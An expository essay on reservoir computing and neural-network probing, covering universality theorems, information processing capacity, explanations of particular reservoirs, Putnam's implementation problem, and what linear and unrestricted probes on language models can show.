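Sugiura and colleagues prove that a reservoir with a single output is enough if the reservoir need not be continuous. They use a space-filling curve, a continuous path that visits every point of a space with more dimensions, such as a square. The space of histories has such a curve g, with positions along it numbered from 0 to 1. For each history, the reservoir outputs a position x at which the curve visits that history, so g(x) is the history. The readout F(g(x)) then gives the correct output for any target F. This readout is a continuous function of one number, so polynomials can approximate it. The proof uses the axiom of choice to select the positions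 and gives no method for building the reservoir. Very similar histories may have positions far apart, so the reservoir lacks fading memory.

This reservoir satisfies a different condition, neighbourhood separation, which Sugiura and colleagues had introduced in their earlier paper. It requires that any two different histories have surrounding neighbourhoods whose states stay apart. A reservoir that meets this condition is universal without fading memory, for signals that start at time 0. They simulated an example of a reservoir without fading memory, made of 40 masses joined by springs, which can come to rest in either of two positions. With a neural network as readout, it did well on NARMA10, a standard benchmark for predicting time series. But the positions of the masses still depend continuously on the input over any finite stretch of time. The dimension argument then shows that they can't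 separate all freely varying inputs, so the new theorem doesn't explain this success.

In *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026) extended the theorem to discrete time and measured an approximate version of neighbourhood separation in a random network of 2,000 units. They varied the overall strength of the network's recurrent connections. With weak connections, the effect of past inputs faded quickly, and with strong ones, the network's activity became unstable or its units saturated. Separation and accuracy on the benchmark tasks were both best in a narrow range just short of instability, and a linear readout was enough for those tasks. Random connections alone were therefore not enough for good performance. The inputs all came from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, so three starting values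 determined each whole input sequence. A network of 2,000 units has more than enough dimensions to represent a three-dimensional set of histories, even though it could not separate all possible sequences.

Discrete inputs remove the obstacle more simply. Suppose that the input is a series of coin tosses, +1 or −1, and that the reservoir has one variable,

x(t) = u(t) + x(t − 1)/3.

If two histories first differ k steps back, the difference in that toss changes the state by 2/3ᵏ, and differences in earlier tosses can cancel at most half of that change. The states therefore differ by at least 1/3ᵏ, so different histories always produce different states. The reservoir also has fading memory, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies to x alone. This means polynomials in x can approximate every time-invariant target with fading memory, which makes this single leaky variable strongly universal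 for coin tosses.

Such a network would be useless in practice. Two histories that first differ 20 steps back may lead to states only 0.0000000003 apart, so even very slight noise would erase the difference.

### The budget of a linear readout

Researchers usually train linear readouts, and for these the number of state variables sets a strict limit. Information processing capacity measures it. The capacity for a target z is

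C(z) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error of a linear readout)/(mean of z²).

A network's capacity for a target is 1 if some linear readout reproduces the target exactly and 0 if none does better than always outputting zero. If the targets are mutually uncorrelated and average zero, and the readout may add a constant, then the capacities of a network with N state variables for all such targets add up to at most N.

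This limit follows from treating functions of the input as vectors, with uncorrelated functions at right angles to each other. The linear readouts of N variables, once centred on zero, form a space of at most N dimensions. If e₁, …, eₙ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space, the capacity for a target of length 1 is the sum of its squared components along them. The squared components of any set of perpendicular targets of length 1 along each eᵢ add up to at most 1, so the total capacity is at most N.

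For two coin tosses, the three uncorrelated targets are u(t), u(t − 1) and their product. The four reservoirs from the two-delay example have the following capacities.

| State | u(t) | u(t − 1) | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(t) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u(t) and u(t − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| u(t) + 2u(t − 1) | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 1 |
| u(t), u(t − 1) and their product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No reservoir with two variables allows exact linear readouts of all three targets. If such a reservoir has the same capacity for each target, that capacity is at most 2/3. The last k tosses have 2ᵏ − 1 such targets, one for each product of one or more of the tosses. Twenty tosses have 1,048,575 targets, so a circuit with 270 state variables, like the one in the 2004 experiment, has an average capacity of at most 0.03% per target, although its capacity for a few of them can still be very high.

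Nonlinear readouts have a higher limit. A quadratic readout is a linear readout of the variables together with all their squares and pairwise products, so for 270 variables the limit rises to 36,855. This is how (x² − 5)/4 could recover the product from x = u(t) + 2u(t − 1), even though the linear capacity for that product is zero.

A reservoir with fading memory reaches the maximum total capacity for its size as long as none of its variables is a weighted sum of the others. Two reservoirs of the same size can therefore have the same total capacity but work quite differently. How the capacity divides among targets is more informative. Nokkala, Centrone and Arzani (2026) show this in *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* for reservoirs that update their state linearly after a preprocessing step that may be nonlinear. If the preprocessing uses only the current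 input, the capacity for functions of the input at any one delay can't exceed what the preprocessed input provides.

For example, a linear reservoir with 50 variables can reach a total capacity of 50 when its inputs are independent numbers between −1 and 1, fed in unchanged. But each variable is a weighted sum of past inputs, so no linear readout can recover any part of the square of an earlier input. Inputs at other delays don't help, because they are uncorrelated with that square.

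The same bound can be used to test for nonlinearity. If linear readouts recover more at some delay than the preprocessed input allows, the reservoir can't be linear. Nokkala and colleagues propose a test of this kind for optical quantum reservoirs, where adding or removing single photons breaks the bound. Readouts can therefore rule out linear mechanisms without an examination of the connections, if the experimenter controls the inputs and knows the preprocessing. This is an exception to the claim that readouts alone can't show how a network works, but the test doesn't identify which nonlinear mechanism is present.

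### Trained networks and the theorem's conditions

Most networks that researchers probe take finite inputs, unlike a reservoir driven by an endless signal. A feedforward network, such as an image classifier, processes one input of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) up to a maximum length. In a typical language model, the state at each position depends on the token there and the ones before it.

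| Condition in Theorem 1 | Image classifier | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Compact set of inputs | met, if pixel values are bounded | met, since only finitely many sequences are possible |
| Time invariance | does not apply | not met in general, since a token's position can matter |
| Fading memory | becomes ordinary continuity, which usually holds | met only because the sequence has a maximum length |
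| Separation | impossible in a layer narrower than the input, if pixels vary continuously | possible in a layer of any width |
| Readouts with the approximation property | not met by linear probes | not met by linear probes |
| Freedom to choose the reservoir | not met | not met |

For the language model, the conditions about time matter little, because one can treat each whole sequence as a single input from a finite set. If a layer has a different state for every sequence, then for any assignment of outputs to sequences, some polynomial in the state produces those outputs, so the one fixed network is strongly universal. Trained language models may not meet this condition. A network that merely stored its input would also be universal in this sense, because the result requires only that the states differ.

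The readout could also be extremely large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a readout for an arbitrary function of them may need a separate coefficient for each sequence. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 units has only 4,096 weights and a constant. By the capacity limit, such probes can exactly recover at most 4,096 mutually uncorrelated targets that average zero, out of roughly 10⁴⁷. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to expect a linear probe for a particular feature to succeed on a particular trained network. If one does succeed, the explanation must come from the network, the inputs or the feature.

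## How are reservoirs explained, if not by the theorem?

Researchers have explained particular reservoirs by changing their parts and analyzing their equations, often using trained readouts to take measurements. The proof of Theorem 1 does not describe how any reservoir works.

### Where a simulated circuit keeps its memory

One example comes from the 2002 paper itself, in which four linear readouts had to identify the template behind each segment of a spike train. Maass and colleagues used a circuit of 135 neurons with a single input channel. The random templates for each quarter-second segment had about five spikes each, and noise shifted every spike by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds. Each run used 1,000 training examples and 500 new test inputs. The published accuracies are averages over 50 runs, each with new templates and a newly wired circuit.

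The readouts could recover information about segments that had ended hundreds of milliseconds earlier, even though the neurons had a time constant of only 30 milliseconds. A trace decaying at that rate would shrink by a factor of about 70 billion in 750 milliseconds. Maass and colleagues ran the control with static synapses because of this puzzle, and accuracy fell for all but the last segment. They had rescaled the static synapses to keep average activity about the same, so a change in overall activity is unlikely to explain the loss.

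Recordings of the circuit's activity suggested a reason. With dynamic synapses, the circuit responded differently to each of four successive input spikes, depending on what had come before. With static synapses, it gave nearly the same response each time, except to a spike that arrived just 20 milliseconds after another. A comparison of six kinds of circuit also found that recall of the third segment was poor when there were no recurrent connections, and when connections were so numerous and long that activity became chaotic.

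The readouts measured how much the state revealed about each segment, but Maass and colleagues had to change the synapses to identify them as a source of the memory. They offered their account of the firing patterns only as a possible explanation. A drop in a linear readout's accuracy can also mean that information is still present but harder to extract. However, they reported that adding neurons to the readout modules barely improved performance, which suggests that the circuit was the main limit.

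### Linear reservoirs as autoregression

If a reservoir's units are linear, its whole computation fits in one formula. Bollt (2020), in *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?*, used this case to ask where the randomness goes when a randomly connected network makes good forecasts. Let the state be x(t) = Ax(t − 1) + Cu(t), where A and C are random matrices, and let the readout be y(t) = Wx(t). Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives

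y(t) = WC·u(t) + WAC·u(t − 1) + WA²C·u(t − 2) + …

The output is a weighted sum of past inputs, in which the input from j steps ago has the coefficient WAʲC. When the target is the next value of the input, this is a vector autoregression, a standard forecasting method in econometrics. The random matrices affect the output only through these coefficients, and training adjusts W to bring them as close as possible to the best ones.

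For example, suppose a reservoir has two units. At each step, one keeps half of its previous value and the other keeps a quarter, and both add the new input. With readout weights w₁ and w₂, the input from j steps ago has the coefficient w₁/2ʲ + w₂/4ʲ in the output. If the target is the previous input, the coefficient should be 1 for j = 1 and 0 for every other j. The weights 4 and −4 give the correct coefficients, 0 and 1, for the two latest inputs. But the next two coefficients are 0.75 and about 0.44, so the output also depends on older inputs. Two weights can set only two coefficients freely, and each added unit with a different decay rate lets the readout set one more.

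Reservoir units usually have an S-shaped response, which is close to linear only for small inputs. Bollt compared linear and nonlinear reservoirs on the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard forecasting test in which the rate of change depends on a delayed value. The nonlinear reservoir, with 500 units, forecast much better than the linear one, but the linear one did quite well once the readout also received the square of each unit's activity. Each unit's activity in a linear reservoir is a weighted sum of past inputs, so squaring it gives terms that multiply pairs of those inputs. For example, (u(t) + ½u(t − 1))² contains the product u(t)·u(t − 1). The result is a nonlinear autoregression, which again has explicit coefficients.

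In *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2021), Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues then removed the reservoir. Their method stores recent inputs, computes products of them and fits a linear readout to the results. It did very well on standard reservoir tasks with less training data and no random matrices. With d signals observed at k moments, the version with pairwise products has 1 + dk + dk(dk + 1)/2 features, or 28 for the three variables of the Lorenz system at two moments. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) explains that the features for all time steps can be calculated in parallel because there is no state to update. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the features. According to *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024), forecasts can be poor if the features leave out the nonlinearities of the system that produced the data.

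For a linear reservoir, then, the formula explains how the connections produce the output. But someone who knew only the coefficients couldn't tell whether they came from a recurrent network, because a row of delays with the same coefficients gives the same outputs without one.

### Random mixtures of a power series

The random reservoirs of Cuchiero and colleagues, which appeared above as an example of strong universality, also come with an explanation of why random connections can work. It starts from the Volterra series, which extends the ordinary power series to functions of an input history:

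y(t) = Σ g₁(i)·u(t − i) + Σ g₂(i, j)·u(t − i)·u(t − j) + …

Here g₁(3) is the coefficient for the separate effect of the input from three steps ago, and g₂(0, 1) is a coefficient for the joint effect of the last two inputs. The coefficients come from the derivatives of the target's output with respect to past inputs, evaluated where all inputs are zero. In the full-sized reservoir from the last section, each product has its own component, so the readout only has to supply the coefficients.

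Each unit in the random reservoir instead holds a different random combination of the products, and training adjusts the readout's weights to make the wanted terms add up while the others nearly cancel. This is possible because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so different products leave nearly separate traces in the state. The explanation applies to reservoirs that multiply their state by polynomials in the input, but not to the spiking circuits of 2002.

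### Writing programs into a reservoir

Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, worked out what each unit of a more conventional reservoir represents, and then calculated readouts without any training. Their reservoir obeys

(1/γ)·dr/dt = −r + g(Ar + Bx + d),

where r is the state, x the input, g an S-shaped function and γ a rate. They approximated the equation near a chosen operating point, so that it became linear in the state but kept its nonlinear dependence on the input. They could then solve it and expand the solution as a sum of products of the inputs and their time derivatives. The coefficients of this sum follow from A, B and d.

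In the simplest case, a single linear unit with dr/dt = γ(x − r), the expansion is

r = x − x′/γ + x″/γ² − …

where x′ and x″ are the first and second derivatives of the input. With γ = 1 the unit holds x − x′ + x″ − …, and with γ = 2 it holds x − x′/2 + x″/4 − …. Subtracting the first from the second and doubling the result gives x′ − 1.5x″ + …, which is close to the input's rate of change if the input varies slowly. Anyone who knows the two rates can write down this readout without having seen any data.

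Kim and Bassett did the same for whole networks. One readout rotated a chaotic three-dimensional signal, typically with an error below 1%. They also fed the output back as input, choosing readout weights that reproduced a signal's value and its rate of change under a desired equation. The reservoir then generated the signal by itself. They programmed one reservoir this way to follow the Lorenz system and a second to simulate the first. They built logic gates from an equation whose solution settles at 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the inputs, and combined the gates into an adder and a latch that stores one bit. The latch has no fading memory, which is possible because Theorem 1 does not apply to the system once its output is fed back. They also programmed a version of the video game Pong.

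These programs are strong evidence that the expansion describes how the reservoirs work, because Kim and Bassett predicted what the readouts would do before running anything. They needed to know the reservoir's connections to make the predictions. The expansion is local, so its accuracy depends on the state staying near the operating point.

### Theories from 2025 and 2026

*Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reservoir can store a sequence of symbols and predicts how often a readout will recall them correctly. In one of the paper's reservoirs, the units form a ring. Each symbol has its own random pattern of +1s and −1s, one number per unit. At every step, the reservoir moves all its values one place around the ring and adds the new symbol's pattern. The pattern of a symbol that arrived d steps ago has therefore moved d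 places, which marks when it arrived. To recall that symbol, the readout shifts the state back by d places, compares it with each symbol's pattern and picks the best match. The readout's weights can be calculated directly from the reservoir's, so this version needs no training.

Errors occur because all the symbols share the same units. With 1,000 units, the correct pattern contributes 1,000 to its own match, while every other stored symbol adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32. If the reservoir holds 50 other symbols, a given wrong pattern will beat the correct one less than once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 others, it will do so about 24% of the time. This simple version keeps every symbol at full strength, so errors come only from the number of symbols stored. Most of the reservoirs that Kleyko and colleagues studied also weaken old symbols, through decay or through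 units with an S-shaped response.

Their general theory treats the match scores as normally distributed and calculates the probability that the correct match has the highest score. Across thirty kinds of echo state network, with linear and S-shaped units and with trained and untrained readouts, the measured accuracies consistently agreed with the predictions. The theory can therefore also guide design, and Kleyko and colleagues used it to find the settings that give one network the most memory. However, the networks only had to recall symbols from random sequences, so the results are weaker evidence about reservoirs that have to transform their inputs.

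Saqib and Padoan (2026), in *The internal model principle in reservoir computing*, deal with forecasting. They assume that the training signal comes from some other dynamical system, the generator, with a state w that changes according to dw/dt = Sw and produces the signal Lw. A linear reservoir, dx/dt = Fx + Gu, then settles into a state that depends only on w. After a transient, x = Πw, where the matrix Π is the solution of

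FΠ + GL = ΠS.

If the readout can reproduce the signal exactly from Πw, feeding its output back into the reservoir creates a copy of the generator's dynamics inside the reservoir. Control engineers call such a copy an internal model. Saqib and Padoan prove a similar result for nonlinear reservoirs, in which x becomes a nonlinear function of w.

The copy usually occupies only some of the reservoir's dimensions, and matching the signal doesn't determine what happens in the rest. Take a constant signal w and two units, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u. They settle at w and w/2, so a readout ax₁ + bx₂ reproduces the signal whenever a + b/2 = 1. Both a = 1, b = 0 and a = −3, b = 8 satisfy this. But once the output becomes the input, small disturbances shrink as e⁻²ᵗ with the first readout and grow as e²ᵗ with the second, so two readouts that are equally accurate on the training signal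 can produce a stable forecaster and an unstable one. Saqib and Padoan show that noise, initial transients and the details of the fitting procedure determine which one training finds. The two can be distinguished from the equations of the closed loop, but not from their accuracy on recorded states.

Another approach is to remove parts of a reservoir until it stops working. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* gives the usual account, in which recurrent connections provide memory and nonlinear interactions expand the input into many dimensions. Metzner and colleagues examined how much recurrence and nonlinearity particular tasks need. Their standard reservoir had 50 units with weak random connections. In some versions, they kept only each unit's connection to itself or joined the units in a single loop. They also tried several other activation functions.

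One of their tasks was to classify points in a square divided into 36 patches, each randomly assigned to one of two classes. The readout received the reservoir's state as soon as a point had entered. Under the standard settings, all units start each episode at zero, so the recurrent connections contribute nothing at that moment, and the reservoir is only a layer of 50 fixed nonlinear functions of the point's two coordinates. Success on this task would therefore not be evidence of recurrent computation. Metzner and colleagues also found that features researchers often treat as secondary, such as the input connections, the steepness of the units' response and the exact timing of the readout, were critical in some tasks.

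### When does a physical system compute something?

All these accounts split the computation between a reservoir and its readout. If any readout is allowed, it is unclear what the reservoir itself computes. Philosophers use the term "implementation problem" for the general question of when a physical system carries out a computation.

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states according to fixed rules. A rock, for example, is always changing slightly, so it is in four different physical states at four successive moments. If we label the first and third states "A" and the other two "B", the rock has gone through the sequence A, B, A, B, as would an automaton that alternates between A and B. With different labels, we could match the rock to any other sequence of four. Putnam wanted to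 discredit the view that having a mind is just a matter of implementing the right automaton.

*Putnamizing the Liquid State* (Kirby 2009) applies Putnam's argument to reservoirs. A readout groups the reservoir's states by the output each should produce, much as Putnam's labels group the states of the rock. The single leaky variable from the last section is strongly universal for coin tosses, so if a successful readout were enough to show that a reservoir computes the target, this one variable would be computing every time-invariant target with fading memory at once.

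A common reply to Putnam is that the labels do the computing, because someone has to work out what the automaton does before knowing how to label the rock. Similarly, the readout of the leaky variable must recover the tosses from a single number and then calculate the target. This suggests restricting the readout. With linear readouts, the variable has a total information processing capacity of at most 1 to divide among all uncorrelated targets, so it no longer computes everything. But what a reservoir computes then depends on which readouts are allowed. A reservoir that stores the last two inputs counts as computing their product if quadratic readouts are allowed, but not if only linear ones are. Even a linear readout can do most of the computation, as Metzner and colleagues found on some tasks.

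David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also have the right causal structure, so that relations among the physical states mirror those among the automaton's states. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock did, not what it would have done from a different starting state or with a different input. Trained readouts do better on this point because their weights stay fixed on new inputs, such as the 500 test spike trains in each run of the memory experiment. Success on new inputs supports the claim that the reservoir and readout together compute the function, but it doesn't show how much of the computing the reservoir does.

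Chalmers also found that requiring the right behaviour under other circumstances was not enough. Kirby recounts that Chalmers repaired Putnam's construction by giving the physical system a clock, a dial for selecting among states and something like a video camera to record its inputs. A row of delays is this kind of recorder. Chalmers therefore divided the system's state into separate components and required the interactions between physical parts to match those between the parts of the computation. The leaky variable has only one part, so it fails this test for any computation with several interacting parts.

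Other philosophers put the constraint elsewhere. Matthias Scheutz proposed mapping computations onto a physical theory of the device, such as the theory of electric circuits, so that nobody could invent convenient states. David Joslin argued for starting from a real system and asking which computations it can be seen as doing well. Kirby answers that training limits the arbitrariness. Two training runs may divide the reservoir's states differently, but each division has to serve the task. Since training uses only the outputs to measure success, as Kirby acknowledges, it constrains the machine as a whole but leaves open how the work is divided inside it.

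The ring reservoir of Kleyko and colleagues is a stronger case. In their explanation, the connections around the ring shift each symbol's pattern by one place per step, which lets us predict what would happen in circumstances that never arose in the experiments. If someone cut one connection in a ring of 1,000 units, a pattern would lose one value at every step, as that value reached the cut. A symbol stored 100 steps earlier would have lost a tenth of its pattern, while the newest symbol would still be intact.

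## What does a successful probe show?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's states, and the probe correctly predicts the part of speech of almost every word. Whether this shows that the model has learned about parts of speech depends on which functions the probe can compute, because a powerful enough probe could do just as well on a scrambled copy of the text.

### Probes without restrictions

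The logic of Theorem 1 applies most directly when the probe can be any function. Suppose a network is injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different states, and the number of possible inputs is finite. Then, as noted earlier for language models, any property of the input can be computed by some polynomial in the state. The property could be the part of speech of the last word, the number of vowels in the text, or whether White can force a win in a chess position that the text describes. Injectivity replaces the separation property in the theorem, and the freedom to use any function replaces the approximation property.

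A perfect probe for a property exists exactly when inputs that share a state never differ in that property. The success of an unrestricted probe therefore shows only that the network gives different states to inputs that differ in the property. This can be a real discovery. The result of Nikolić and colleagues was one because a cat's visual cortex could easily have lost all trace of a letter once another had replaced it. For a language model, the same kind of result is predictable.

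### Do language models keep all inputs apart?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer's state at the last token of a prompt is almost surely different for every prompt. Their theorem has the following conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for generating text, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
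- Each component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Common activation functions such as GELU and tanh qualify.
- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the squared distance between the states of two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token on which they differ to the last position. Initial weights drawn at random from a density therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and the same holds for all pairs of prompts at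 once because there are finitely many. Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient step can't map a region of positive volume onto a set of measure zero, except at weights that have probability zero.

The theorem holds before training as well as after, so injectivity is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

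The theorem treats states as lists of exact real numbers, which computers don't store. A layer of 4,096 units with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more 4,200-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. Such a pair is unlikely to turn up by chance, but a single stored state can't literally be "lossless" for prompts that long.

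An inverse can exist without there being a practical way to compute it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found one, an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the states at every position in one layer. Working from left to right, it tries tokens at each position until the model produces the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the states of GPT-2 Small without error, averaging 28 seconds per prompt.

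A probe could run this algorithm first and then pass the recovered text to any program. With a chess engine attached, it would evaluate positions as well as the engine does, whether or not the language model could play chess. Less obviously, any probe powerful enough to do a task itself can succeed even if the language model can't do the task. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the real example of image-captioning systems built by training a language model on the output of a frozen image encoder. Formally, the language model is a probe on the encoder, but nobody would say that the encoder writes the captions.

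Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound basis for probing, because it means a failed probe can't be due to missing information. They are right about failed probes, but injectivity also guarantees that an unrestricted probe will succeed.

A similar problem affects causal abstraction, in which researchers map a network's states to the variables of a proposed algorithm and check that changes to either have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions that include injectivity, any network can match any algorithm with the same outputs if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

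### Linear probes on a finite sample

Most probes are linear, and a linear probe can't compute every function of the input. But researchers train it on a limited number of examples, and it may be able to fit any labels for those examples.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how often this happens. Take P points in N dimensions, and consider the 2ᴾ ways to divide them into two classes. A linear probe without a constant term can produce a division if a plane through the origin separates the two classes. (In N dimensions, a "plane" has N − 1 dimensions.) The points must be in general position, which here means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of divisions that a linear probe can produce is then

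C(P, N) = 2·[(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)],

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose that a plane separates the first P points correctly. If such a plane can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so this division of the old points gives two divisions of the new set. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(P, N−1) divisions are of the kind that gives two. Therefore

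C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1),

and applying this repeatedly from C(1, N) = 2 leads to the formula.

If P ≤ N, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2ᴾ⁻¹, so all 2ᴾ divisions are possible. If P = 2N, it includes N of the 2N terms. Because the terms are symmetrical, these N add up to half the total, so half of all divisions are possible. A constant term in the probe adds one dimension. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 units can therefore fit any labels for 4,097 examples in general position, and half of all possible labellings for 8,194 such examples.

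General position is a finite-sample version of the separation property, and neither requires anything specific of the network. Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore no evidence about what a layer represents. Alain and Bengio guarded against this problem when they probed Inception v3, an image classifier whose early layers had a few million features, more than the roughly 1.3 million training images in ImageNet. They trained their probes on a random subset of the features.

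The usual safeguard is to measure accuracy on held-out examples, which the probe has not seen in training. If the labels are coin tosses, a probe may fit every training example, but it will get only half of the held-out ones right on average. With 1,000 held-out examples, chance would very rarely give an accuracy above 55%.

The same recursion shows when the training examples determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if two planes that fit the training data give the new point different labels. Among the labellings that a linear probe can fit, the fraction that leave a new point's label ambiguous is C(P, N−1)/C(P, N). For 100 dimensions, the fractions are as follows.

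| Training examples | Labellings that a linear probe can fit | Share of these that leave a new example ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | almost all |
| 200 | 50% | 89% |
| 300 | about 3 in a billion | 49% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |

Cover concluded that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training examples exceeds the capacity of the separating surfaces, which for these planes in N dimensions is 2N. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a perfect fit would be surprising even on the training data if the labels were unrelated to the states.

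High accuracy on held-out data shows that a simple rule connects states and labels beyond the examples used to find it, but not what the rule depends on. For example, if "walk" appears in both the training and held-out sentences, a probe that had only learned to recognise that word and call it a verb would usually be right.

### Information is never added

Probes often work better on a network's deeper layers than on its earlier ones, but the deeper layers cannot contain more information, in the technical sense, about the property being probed.

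Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information. Let T be a label, such as a part of speech, and R a network's state. Then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the average number of bits needed to identify the label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the state. No probe can bring the uncertainty below H(T | R), so any probe gives a lower limit for the mutual information, apart from sampling error. The best probe gives the tightest limit. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, against the common advice to keep probes simple.

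By the data-processing inequality, computing something from a variable can't add information about anything else. So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where T is the part of speech, R is the network's states and S is the sentence it received. If the network is injective, its states also determine the sentence, so the reverse inequality holds and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore give the same number for every layer of every injective network. That number would measure a property of language, namely how strongly sentences determine parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the states of BERT, an early transformer language model, are unique to each sentence. The later theorem is for decoder-only models, so it doesn't cover BERT.

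Neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova and colleagues recount. If someone can recognise a face, the activity of their retina must have contained the information needed to do so. A researcher with a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify the face from that activity, even though the retina doesn't recognise faces.

Alain and Bengio had noticed the same puzzle in 2016. They trained linear probes to predict the object in a photograph from successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. Yet each layer could only keep or lose information from the one before. They compared this to a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who has to recognize the lion quickly can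 only use the picture.

The information becomes easier to extract, which affects even powerful probes. Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Their baseline was fastText, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech, in bits, for four of the languages.

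| Language | Without any input | With the fastText vector | With the BERT state |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

If BERT's states are unique, each state determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT's column should never have the higher number. But it does in Finnish and Turkish, and BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes could not extract everything from a limited training set. Their experiment therefore also measured ease of extraction, which they had said was hard to define and had recommended for future work.

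Mutual information also doesn't measure what a network has learned. A city's name determines its longitude, so in this technical sense the name already carries all the information about longitude, and no network state can add to it. But suppose a probe trained on some cities gives the right longitudes for cities on other continents. The probe can't have learned these from its training examples, and the spelling of the names is little help, so the network must have supplied them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that researchers have found the latitude and longitude of places to be linearly represented in LLaMA 2. The argument about unrestricted probes implies that a probe for longitude exists, but not that anyone could find one from a few hundred examples. When someone does, the success is partly due to the network.

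### Control tasks

If an unrestricted probe can always succeed, we can either restrict it or measure how much of the success comes from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) took the second approach. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill and tools as well as their materials.

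To build a control task for parts of speech, one gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and then relabels the whole data set accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the tag "adverb", it is an adverb wherever it occurs, in training and in testing. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

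selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural network probes but more selective. The neural network probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other, and changing their design could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy.

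Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that assigns the most frequent tag to any new word. If 5% of the test words are new and the most frequent tag is correct for a fifth of them, the table is right 96% of the time. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

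*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe that worked by prompting a language model was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the states may contain information about the random tags. A state that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag, just as the state of an injective network determines every other property of its input. So control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, and selectivity can't cleanly separate their contributions.

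Control tasks are still useful for ruling out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which kept the differences between positions but removed any other link between states and labels.

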